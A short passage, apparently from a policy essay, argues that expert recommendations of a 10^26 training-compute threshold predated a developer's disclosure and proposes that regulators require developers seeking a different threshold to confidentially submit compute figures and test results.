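Both recommendations, however, came before Anthropic's disclosure showed how much a threshold of 10^26 would miss. Independent experts could recommend that number because they lacked figures that a developer already had. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring any developer that asks for a different threshold to confidentially submit the training compute and test results of its own recent models. A company that refused could still comment, but officials would have good reason to give its opinion less weight.
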